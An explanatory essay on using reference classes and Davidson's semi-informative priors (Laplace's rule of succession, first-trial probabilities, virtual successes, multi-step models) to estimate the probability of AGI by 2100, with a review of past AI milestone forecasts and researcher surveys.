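# Reference classes for estimating the probability of artificial general intelligence this century

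## What is being estimated and what a reference class is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Building it has been an aim of AI research since the field began at a Dartmouth conference in 1956. The quantity being estimated is the probability that somebody will develop AGI by the end of 2100.

One way to estimate the probability of AGI this century is to treat the pursuit of AGI as one member of a larger class of efforts, such as scientific research or technological innovation, and ask how often and how fast those efforts have reached their goals. The larger class is called the reference class. Tom Davidson made the most detailed attempt of this kind in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He deliberately ignored how capable AI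 systems were and estimated the probability at about 20%. Any such estimate depends on what counts as AGI and which reference class the forecaster chooses.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) credits Mark Gubrud with the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper about systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any kind of operation. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001.

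Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hanna and Bender (2025) cite that wording in *The Myth of AGI* when they argue that the term has no precise meaning and that organisations define it to suit their own economic arrangements. They have a point about loose usage, but a forecast needs only one definition that stays fixed. From here on, except where a source uses another definition, AGI has Davidson's meaning: a computer program, or several programs, that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than the human would.

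The word "cognitive" leaves out physical work such as plumbing. The standard is the performance of the best human at each task, which is well above the average. The condition on cost rules out a system that could match a good lawyer only at a hundred times the lawyer's fee. Davidson does not require a single all-purpose system, so a collection of narrower programs that together covered all the tasks would count, even if nobody was using them.

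Surveys of AI researchers usually concern something slightly different. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". This is stricter than Davidson's AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to outperform people, not just match them. They defined "full automation of labour" as achieved when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude work for which being human is a qualification, such as jury service.

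An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and full automation ought to arrive at about the same time. Yet the respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116, after the century ends, for full automation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured adoption despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the wording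 of the question excluded.

The labels also vary in meaning, so two forecasts of "HLMI" may be forecasts of different events. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and means that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. They cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. Software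 may spread much faster, but AGI could still arrive in 2095 without AI having transformed the world by 2100. Systems well short of AGI could also transform an economy if they automated enough of the right work.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most exact recent definition of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. That is four times Davidson's figure. Some of the difference may come from the panel's less demanding definition, which allows a higher cost and performance below that of the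 best human. The panel members could also use everything they knew about AI in 2026, which Davidson had set aside.

By then some people in the industry thought that AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, and within days of the two statements OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which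 test practical computer work. Earlier models were uneven too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, rated them on ten cognitive abilities and found them strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. Whether such results amount to AGI depends on how one defines it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), separates generality from level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares about generality, told him that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns from far less material. Davidson's definition requires both breadth and the ability of the best human, and Astra's low scores on practical computer work are hard to reconcile with "virtually any cognitive task".

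### The curriculum team

The idea of forecasting from similar cases owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story Kahneman used to explain it. Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months they thought the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. One member then asked another, a distinguished expert on curriculum development, to think of similar teams at the same stage and say how long they had needed.

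The expert said that about 40% of those teams had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

The expert had made two forecasts of the same thing. On his slip of paper he took the inside view, forecasting from the project's own aims, resources and obstacles. When he thought about the other teams, he took the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases had turned out and ignoring the details of this one. The other teams were his reference class. The frequency of an outcome within a reference class is its base rate, so the base rate of giving up was about 40%. He already knew how the other teams had fared when he filled in his slip, but he hadn't used that information. Kahneman and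 Tversky thought that neglecting such information was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting.

A forecaster taking the inside view of AGI might estimate when researchers will have enough computing power to train it, or when they will have solved a list of open problems. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his longer study, Davidson considers such work valuable but warns that the forecaster may be mistaken about which steps are necessary. He uses the outside view, which he broadens to include loose analogies as well as close ones, to get a starting probability, called the prior. Evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower this probability, and the result is called the posterior.

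### Why the method works for roads

Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman's lesson into a procedure for planners, reference class forecasting, with three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable".
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

He and the consultancy Cowi did this in 2004 for the British Department for Transport. For roads, they compared the actual and forecast costs of 172 completed projects and found that the overrun was no more than 32% in 80% of them. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32% to the estimate, without having to imagine what might go wrong. A motorway estimated at £100 million would be budgeted at £132 million.

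This is possible because there are many similar roads, each with a recorded forecast cost and final cost. The data therefore include bad outcomes as well as good ones. Conditions have also been stable. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts for transport projects had not become more accurate in the 70 years for which data existed, so old overruns remain a fair guide to new ones.

The curriculum expert had only a reference class recalled from memory, yet his outside view was still much nearer the truth than the estimates on the slips of paper. The method can therefore work with some loss of rigour, though this example doesn't show how much. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both difficulties apply to AGI. Davidson says that it has no clear historical analogies,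 and Freitas-Groff (2023), who collected reference classes for disasters caused by superhuman AGI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls such a system "in a real sense unprecedented". Both use reference classes anyway. Davidson argues only that a limited number of them, handled as well as one can, is better than none.

### One case, many classes

Suppose someone wants to know the probability that a particular aircraft will crash. They could look up how often aircraft of all kinds crash, or only aircraft of this make, or only those that this airline has flown in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all of these classes, their crash frequencies differ, and the statistics alone do not determine which class to use. This is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1876 with the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. The estimated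 probability that Smith will live to sixty-one depends on whether he is classed with Englishmen of fifty or with consumptives, because the two groups have different survival rates.

Taking the narrowest class available doesn't work, because enough detail about John Smith leaves a class with only him in it. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed keeping only the features that affect the outcome. A valuer should compare houses with the same number of bathrooms, because that affects the price, but can ignore the colour of the owner's eyes. This is sensible advice for anyone with a database of house sales, who can check which features go with higher prices, but nobody can run that check for AGI. To find out whether it matters more that AGI is software, that it is very ambitious, or that large companies are paying for it, one would need a good number of comparable projects, some of which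 had succeeded.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat the difficulty of finding a good reference class as a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are a very good guide to the next one. A driver's estimated risk of an accident might vary by 20% or so with the data an insurer chooses, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction caused by AI harder still, and they think no reference class tells us anything useful about it. They are writing about extinction rather than the date of AGI, which has closer precedents because people have often set out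 to build something very difficult and have sometimes succeeded. But their remark that the choice of class comes down to the analyst's intuition applies to AGI as well.

### Five candidate classes

The main candidate reference classes for AGI are nested, from narrow to broad. The narrowest is AI safety research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended and do no serious harm, much of which is about advanced AI in particular. It is part of AI research, which is part of computer science, which is part of scientific research. The broadest class is technological innovation, which includes both the steam engine and the microchip. The nesting is only approximate, since people invented much technology without help from science.

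Narrower reference classes contain cases that are more like AGI, but fewer of them. AI research closely resembles the pursuit of AGI because it includes that pursuit, but the field is only seventy years old and its researchers have set few goals of comparable size. Technological innovation offers centuries of finished cases, but it is much less clear what the history of the steam engine implies about a program that can do the jobs of both a lawyer and a physicist.

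It is hard to tell when a research effort has finished. The expert could count a curriculum team that gave up as a failure, but scientists seldom announce that their field has given up on a goal. A goal that nobody has reached after sixty years might be impossible or might be five years away. This is true of AGI, so a forecaster has to decide how far seven decades without success should lower the probability of success in the seven decades that remain before 2100.

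## How a track record of failure becomes a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem, but with a record of successes instead of failures. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even after only two days. The same calculation gives zero for AGI, because no year of research has produced it, but neither record justifies certainty.

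Laplace supposed that the sun had the same chance, p, of rising each day, and that nobody knew what p was. At the outset he treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each sunrise makes the high values more likely and the low ones less likely, by an amount that follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each has become. This average has a simple form, the rule of succession:

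probability that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

Laplace's rule adds two imaginary days to the start of the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises in three real days, the record has four sunrises in five days, so the probability of a sunrise the next day is 4/5.

With AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. If the chance of success in each trial, p, were known, the probability of k failures in a row would be (1 − p)^k. Laplace's weighted average is therefore the integral of p(1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of (1 − p)^k over the same range. The first integral is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) and the second is 1/(k + 1), so the probability of success next year is 1/(k + 2).

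Davidson counts from the end of 1956, which makes 64 failed years by the end of 2020. The probability of AGI in 2021 was then 1/66. If 2021 failed, the probability for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The probability of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That is 80%, which leaves a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. Continuing the product to 2100 gives 65/145, or 45%, and so a 55% probability of AGI by the end of the century.

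### What is wrong with 55%

Davidson rejects these figures because the same rule gives absurd forecasts for 1956. Before any trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1/2, so the scientists at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. An estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 failures, because only those failures have lowered it.

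He compares this to guessing how long a new building will stand. After k failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% probability of success within the next k + 1 trials, so it gives a building that has stood for a month an even chance of coming down within about another month. Anyone who has seen other buildings knows they usually last for decades. The rule leaves out this knowledge and the corresponding knowledge about research.

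The forecasts for 1956 also depend on the length of a trial. The probability of AGI within ten years is 91% with yearly trials, 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials, although nothing about AI research differs between them. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is, so shorter trials add more chances of success early on. This fault fades with time, and by the end of 2020, yearly and monthly trials both give about 20% for AGI by 2036. The excessive optimism does not fade in the same way, and the record is strong evidence against it, because under Laplace's rule the probability of 64 failures in a row was only 1/65.

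### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but treats four of its assumptions as choices:

- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the probability that the first trial succeeds, judged before anyone has tried. For Laplace it is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first judgement. Laplace has one, the imaginary day on which the sun rose.
- The start date is when the forecaster begins to count failures.
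- The definition of a trial is here a calendar year, though a trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson uses reference classes to arrive at his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to his method from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the probability of AGI by 2036 that results from a first-trial probability of 1/300.

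With one virtual success, the formula for the next trial barely changes. Laplace's two imaginary observations become N, of which one is a success and N − 1 are failures. After k real failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + k)

The probability that it fails is (N + k − 1)/(N + k). For n further trials, one multiplies n such fractions:

(N + k − 1)/(N + k) × (N + k)/(N + k + 1) × … × (N + k + n − 2)/(N + k + n − 1)

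Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of at least one success in the next n trials:

n/(N + k + n − 1)

The denominator is the sum of the N − 1 imaginary failures, the k real failures and the n future trials. Before any trials, k is zero, so the formula gives exactly 50% when n is N − 1. Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means judging, as of 1956, that AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

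The length of a trial no longer matters if the forecaster chooses N to match it. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years. N is then 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials. Either way, as of the end of 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.2%.

### From 1956 to 2100

At the end of 2020, k was 64 and n, the number of years left in the century, was 80. If nobody develops AGI before the end of 2026, k will be 70 and n will be 74. The table shows the formula's results for both dates.

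| First-trial probability | Probability, judged in 1956, of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Probability of AGI in 2021 | AGI by 2100, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2100, from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1/66 | 55% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 1/164 | 33% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 | 18% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1/1064 | 7% | 6% |

The values in the last two columns are close because each year without AGI turns a future trial into a past failure. For any forecast to 2100, k and n therefore add up to 144, and the denominator is always N + 143. When N is 300, each year without AGI lowers the probability by 1/443, or about 0.23 percentage points.

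Many people feel that seventy years of failure should count for more than this. How much it should count depends on how likely one thought success was to begin with. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who sees no rain in her first ten days in an unfamiliar country. If she initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, ten dry days should surprise her, and her estimate for the next day falls to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she would expect ten dry days, and her estimate falls only to 1/60.

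Someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 for AGI is like the second traveller. In 1956, that person would have put the probability of 64 years without success at 94%, so those failures only lower their estimate of the probability of AGI in the next 80 years from 7.4% to 7.0%. For someone who began at 1/100, the same failures lower the estimate from 45% to 33%.

The record of failure is much stronger evidence against high estimates than for low ones. People who put the probability of AGI this century at 5% because the field has been trying since 1956 without success are relying on a prior belief that AGI would take many centuries. That belief may be right, but the failures so far are weak evidence for it.

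### How firmly to hold the first judgement

Two forecasters could both start with a probability of 1/100 and learn different amounts from the same failures. Suppose one has studied many similar projects that all proved about equally hard, while the other has only a few loose analogies that point in different directions. The second should lower her estimate faster. The number of virtual successes, v, represents this difference.

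Davidson replaces Laplace's even spread over p with a beta distribution, a family of curves that can pile up near any value between 0 and 1. Its two parameters behave like counts of imaginary successes and failures. With v imaginary successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N, there must be vN imaginary observations in all. After k real failures, the probability for the next trial is v/(vN + k), which is the same as

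1/(N + k/v)

With two virtual successes each failure counts for half as much, and with half a virtual success it counts double. For a forecaster who starts at 1/100, the estimates change as follows:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by judging which updates seem reasonable. With ten, a hundred straight failures lower an annual estimate of 1/100 only to 1/110. He considers that too small a change, because so many failures would have a probability of just 37% if the annual chance were exactly 1/100. With 0.1, fifty failures lower the same estimate to 1/600, which he considers too large a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, but this choice rests on intuition, and he expects readers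 to differ somewhat.

When v is not 1, the formula for the probability over several years is less simple, but multiplying the yearly chances of failure still gives the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in that period. With half a virtual success instead of one, the probability of AGI by 2100, as of the end of 2020, falls from 33% to 23% when N is 100, from 18% to 15% when N is 300, and from 7% to 6% when N is 1,000. These differences somewhat overstate the effect of a smaller v, because someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a century would need to combine it with a higher first-trial probability, which would offset part of the fall.

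If v is extremely large, the forecaster learns nothing from failure. They treat the annual chance as known, and after 10,000 years of failure they would still give the next year the same probability as the first.

### When the failures begin

The year of the Dartmouth conference is the obvious start date, but Davidson also considers 1945, the date of the first digital computer; around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; and around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain. On the view behind the 2000 start date, earlier attempts never had a real chance, so their failure is little evidence about later ones.

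Starting the count in 2000 leaves 20 failures by the end of 2020 instead of 64. This raises the probability of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 40% when N is 100, and from 18% to 20% when N is 300. It makes almost no difference when N is 1,000, because even 64 failures have little effect on the estimate.

The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation. Counting every year equally adds almost 7,000 failures and reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whichever of Davidson's values of N one uses. But this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age had the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the present, so Davidson gives less weight to years in which less was happening. Weighted by world population, the years before 1956 count as 168 trials. Weighting by economic growth gives 220, and weighting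 by technological progress, for which he uses French income per head, gives 139. With N at 300, these extra failures lower the probability of AGI by 2100 from 18% to between 12% and 14%.

When v is 1, each failure has the same effect on the formula as adding 1 to N. Someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, and both will respond to later trials in the same way. A forecaster who wants to count the ancient failures can therefore keep the 1956 start date and choose a larger N.

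### The light bulb objection

All these calculations assume that every year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance without changing the chance itself. The assumption seems a poor description of research, because researchers build on earlier work.

The assumption of a constant but unknown chance of success fits the search for a light bulb filament fairly well. Thomas Edison and his assistants tested thousands of materials. Carbonised cotton thread and bamboo worked, but most materials did not. Theory gave them limited help in choosing what to test, so each test was largely a matter of luck. A long run of failures would have been a reason to think that good filaments were rare.

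But Edison's search was the last part of a much longer effort. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric lighting for centuries without success, because they had no usable source of current. Humphry Davy produced electric light early in the nineteenth century, but not in a form people could use at home. Inventors patented incandescent bulbs some forty years before Edison did, and produced dozens of designs as materials, vacuum pumps and electrical theory improved. Over this longer period, the chance of a cheap, durable bulb began at zero, stayed very low for a long time and then rose steeply.

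AI research between 1956 and 2100 is more like the whole history of electric lighting than like the testing of filaments. If the chance of success were the same every year, AGI would have been more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, because it can first arrive in a later year only if all the earlier years have failed. That can't be right, given how limited computers were in 1957. The objection to the model is therefore correct, and the remaining question is how much it changes the estimate.

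A simple fix is to move the start date. If AGI had no chance of being developed in the first ten years, the count can begin in 1966. Davidson admits that this is crude, because the chance would not have jumped from zero to its full value in one year. A better fix is to build the need for progress into the model.

### Models with several steps

Suppose AGI requires reaching two separate goals, such as good long-term memory and good planning. Each goal has its own first-trial probability and its own track record, and the difficulty of one is independent of the difficulty of the other. The probability of AGI within a given period is then the probability of reaching the first goal in that period multiplied by the probability of reaching the second.

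To compare the two-goal model fairly with the single-goal model, Davidson sets both to give about a 25% probability of AGI in the first hundred years. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single goal, or 1/100 for each of two. The chance of AGI in the first year is then 1 in 300 with one goal and 1 in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100) with two, which is much more plausible for 1957.

The two models then converge. By 2021, after 64 years without AGI, the annual chance is about one in 290 with two goals and one in 364 with one. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with two goals and 4.2% with one. Even with a hundred goals, it is only 6.9%. The probability by 2100 is 23% with two goals and 18% with one.

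Adding requirements raises the estimate because Davidson has fixed the probability of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The two-goal model makes early success less likely, so more of that 25% has to fall in the later decades, which are still to come.

He also simulated a model in which researchers must complete a series of steps in order, at most one a year. The chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the simple model, then climbs higher. With ten steps, the annual chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two of each other.

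The agreement depends on setting up the comparison this way. Someone who thinks AGI needs many separate breakthroughs might reasonably conclude that a 25% chance in the first century was too high from the start. Davidson says he already allowed for this when he chose a first-trial probability of 1/300, since the technologies in his reference classes also required several advances. Readers who think AGI needs unusually many would have to lower that probability themselves.

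In Appendix 12 of his full report he argues more generally that the results come from the inputs and not from the assumption of a constant chance. One can forget about trials and treat the model as a curve that assigns each year a probability, as seen from 1956, of being the year in which AGI arrives. With one virtual success, the probability for year n is

(N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1))

This is a beta-geometric distribution. It is highest in the first year, drops to about a quarter of that height after N − 1 years, and has a very long tail. When N is 300, it still leaves a 3% probability that AGI will take more than 10,000 years.

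Davidson argues that any other reasonable curve based on the same views about how hard AGI is, and how much to learn from failure, would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two. As one check, he tries a flat curve, which gives every year the same probability as the first. He reports 5.3% for 2036 when N is 300 and 16% when N is 100, compared with 4.2% and 8.9% from his own model. But he left out a step, dividing the flat-curve figures by the probability of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, which raises them to 6.8% and 44%.

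The first of these is still within a factor of two, and so, just barely, is the flat curve's figure for 2100, which is 34% against 18%. The 44% is more than a factor of two away, but it comes from a curve on which AGI is certain to arrive by 2056, and a forecaster relying only on the outside view has no grounds for such a deadline. Davidson himself calls the argument inconclusive. He tried only a few models with several steps and none with alternative routes to AGI.

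The objection is stronger if someone claims to know how many steps remain. Davidson's models with several steps use only the fact that AGI has not arrived, so researchers could be one step away or many. In the two-goal model, the 23% probability for 2100 is an average of two cases. The probability would be 33% if researchers had reached one of the goals by the end of 2020, and 11% if they had reached neither.

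The effect is stronger over short periods. Davidson calculates that if three independent goals were still unmet after 64 years, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be below 1%, even with Laplace's very generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each goal. The same assumptions give 22% by 2120, because a century allows enough time to reach all three. The calculation also treats success with some goals as no evidence about the rest, so reaching 997 goals out of 1,000 would not change the estimated chance of reaching the last three. Davidson leaves counts of unmet goals out of his estimate because making one requires judging how close existing AI systems are to AGI.

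## AI research and AI safety research as reference classes

Failures since 1956 can only lower the probability a forecaster gave to success on the first trial, so that starting probability has to come from other evidence. AI research looks like the closest source. People often confuse its record of what researchers have got machines to do with its record of how well anyone predicted when machines would do it.

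### Milestones and their dates

AI researchers seldom set themselves deadlines, so most of the dates available for comparison are predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, describes a more accurate prediction. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Looking only two years ahead helped, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the target did too, because chess, unlike general intelligence, has a widely accepted measure of performance.

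After a demonstration of Russian–English translation in 1954, one of its organisers, Léon Dostert, thought computers might be translating important material in several languages within three to five years. About half a century passed before people routinely used machine translation. A forecast about Go, by contrast, was too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written a leading Go program, guessed that beating a top professional might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016.

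The largest sets of dated predictions come from surveys of researchers by the group AI Impacts. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) reviews the list six and a half years later. Levermore judged that AI systems had done ten of the tasks, while the respondents' probabilities implied that about nine would be done by then.

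The table lists some of the survey tasks alongside the older predictions. For the survey tasks, the predicted date is the year by which the median respondent gave the task a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Milestone | Who predicted it | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1997 |
| Beat the world chess champion | Russell and Norvig, 1995 | 1997 | 1997 |
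| Beat a top professional at Go | Coulom, 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 |
| Translate important material in several languages | Dostert, 1954 | 1957–1959 | decades late |
| Translate as well as bilingual people | 2016 survey | 2023 | unmet in February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 survey | 2019 | met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2016 survey | 2022 | unmet in February 2023 |
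| Write good Python code | 2016 survey | 2026 | met by February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 survey | 2051 | met in substance by 2026 |
| Think up and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2016 survey | 2066 | partly met by 2026 |

Levermore gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of his analysis, which he considers fairly good. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. A forecaster who had given every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI systems had actually done, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that figure in 2016. The respondents did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled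 their dates among the tasks.

Their mistakes depended on the kind of task. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being done by early 2022, but Levermore counted only four of these as done a year later. The other four were folding laundry and three tasks involving computer games. Meanwhile, AI systems had already done six of the fifteen tasks with a median date of 2026, more than three years early. Five of those six involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

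The respondents' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, reports in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but could not solve the hardest problem. In July 2026 several systems got full marks. The Putnam is for undergraduates, unlike the Olympiad, which is for school pupils, but AI systems had also settled more than a dozen open research questions by then, so it would be odd to treat the Putnam as out of reach until 2051. The theorem-proving task is harder to score because the machine had to come up with the theorem as well as prove it, and some people told Cotra that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper.

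Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, when respondents were asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to write a Top 40 song, the median answer was in ten years. When they were asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. How analysts combine the answers matters too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged the respondents' probabilities, which gave 20 of the 32 tasks reaching 50% within ten years, while the median dates in Levermore's table gave 28. Whether the respondents were early or late on a given task can therefore depend on which version of the forecast is scored.

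Later groups of researchers expected faster progress. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* expected many milestones, including assembling any LEGO set, sooner than researchers had in 2016. In 2023, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. By 2026 coding agents were doing software jobs of that size. The 2023 respondents also expected HLMI 13 years sooner than respondents to a similar survey had a year earlier, which suggests that researchers thought they had underestimated the pace of progress.

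### Why milestones don't give a rate for AGI

AI systems achieved ten of the 32 survey tasks in six and a half years, which implies a base rate of about 5.6% a year for each unfinished task. At that rate, they would achieve half the tasks on any list in about 12 years. But Davidson's AGI has to do virtually every cognitive task, and the time needed to finish a list depends on its length. The last of 32 tasks would take about 70 years on average, and the last of 1,000 about 130 years.

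Nobody knows how many separate tasks human intellectual work contains, or whether it divides into separate tasks at all. The calculation treats success on one task as independent of success on another. This was roughly true of Deep Blue, whose methods were of no use for translation. It is much less true of large language models, which improved at essays, code and translation together. The last task might be achieved soon after the median one if one advance makes hundreds of tasks achievable at once, or much later if a few tasks need ideas that nobody has had yet.

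The tasks on such lists are also unrepresentative. People who want to score a forecast choose tasks that are easy to specify and check, and Cotra points out that this also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. No list from 2016 included running a department for five years, which lacks the clear standard of success that playing chess and solving competition problems have.

AI research has not yet produced AGI, and this will be true whenever anyone forecasts its arrival, since nobody would need a forecast once AGI had been built. A base rate taken from the field would therefore rest on seventy years of failure, which the formula already counts as k. Using those years to choose a low first-trial probability as well would count them twice.

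The milestones are still evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, so they are a reason to revise the prior. But basing the prior on them would mean giving up Davidson's plan to ignore current capabilities.

### Predictions of AGI

Some of the field's founders were very confident of rapid progress. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-organised the Dartmouth conference, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Both were wrong, and people often quote them as evidence that AI researchers always expect AGI too soon.

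The quotations exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that their predictions were apparently more pessimistic than the six early public statements in a widely used collection. The researchers Michie surveyed were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. Journalists and historians remember bold claims, and researchers who expected AGI to take more than fifty years had less reason to say so publicly.

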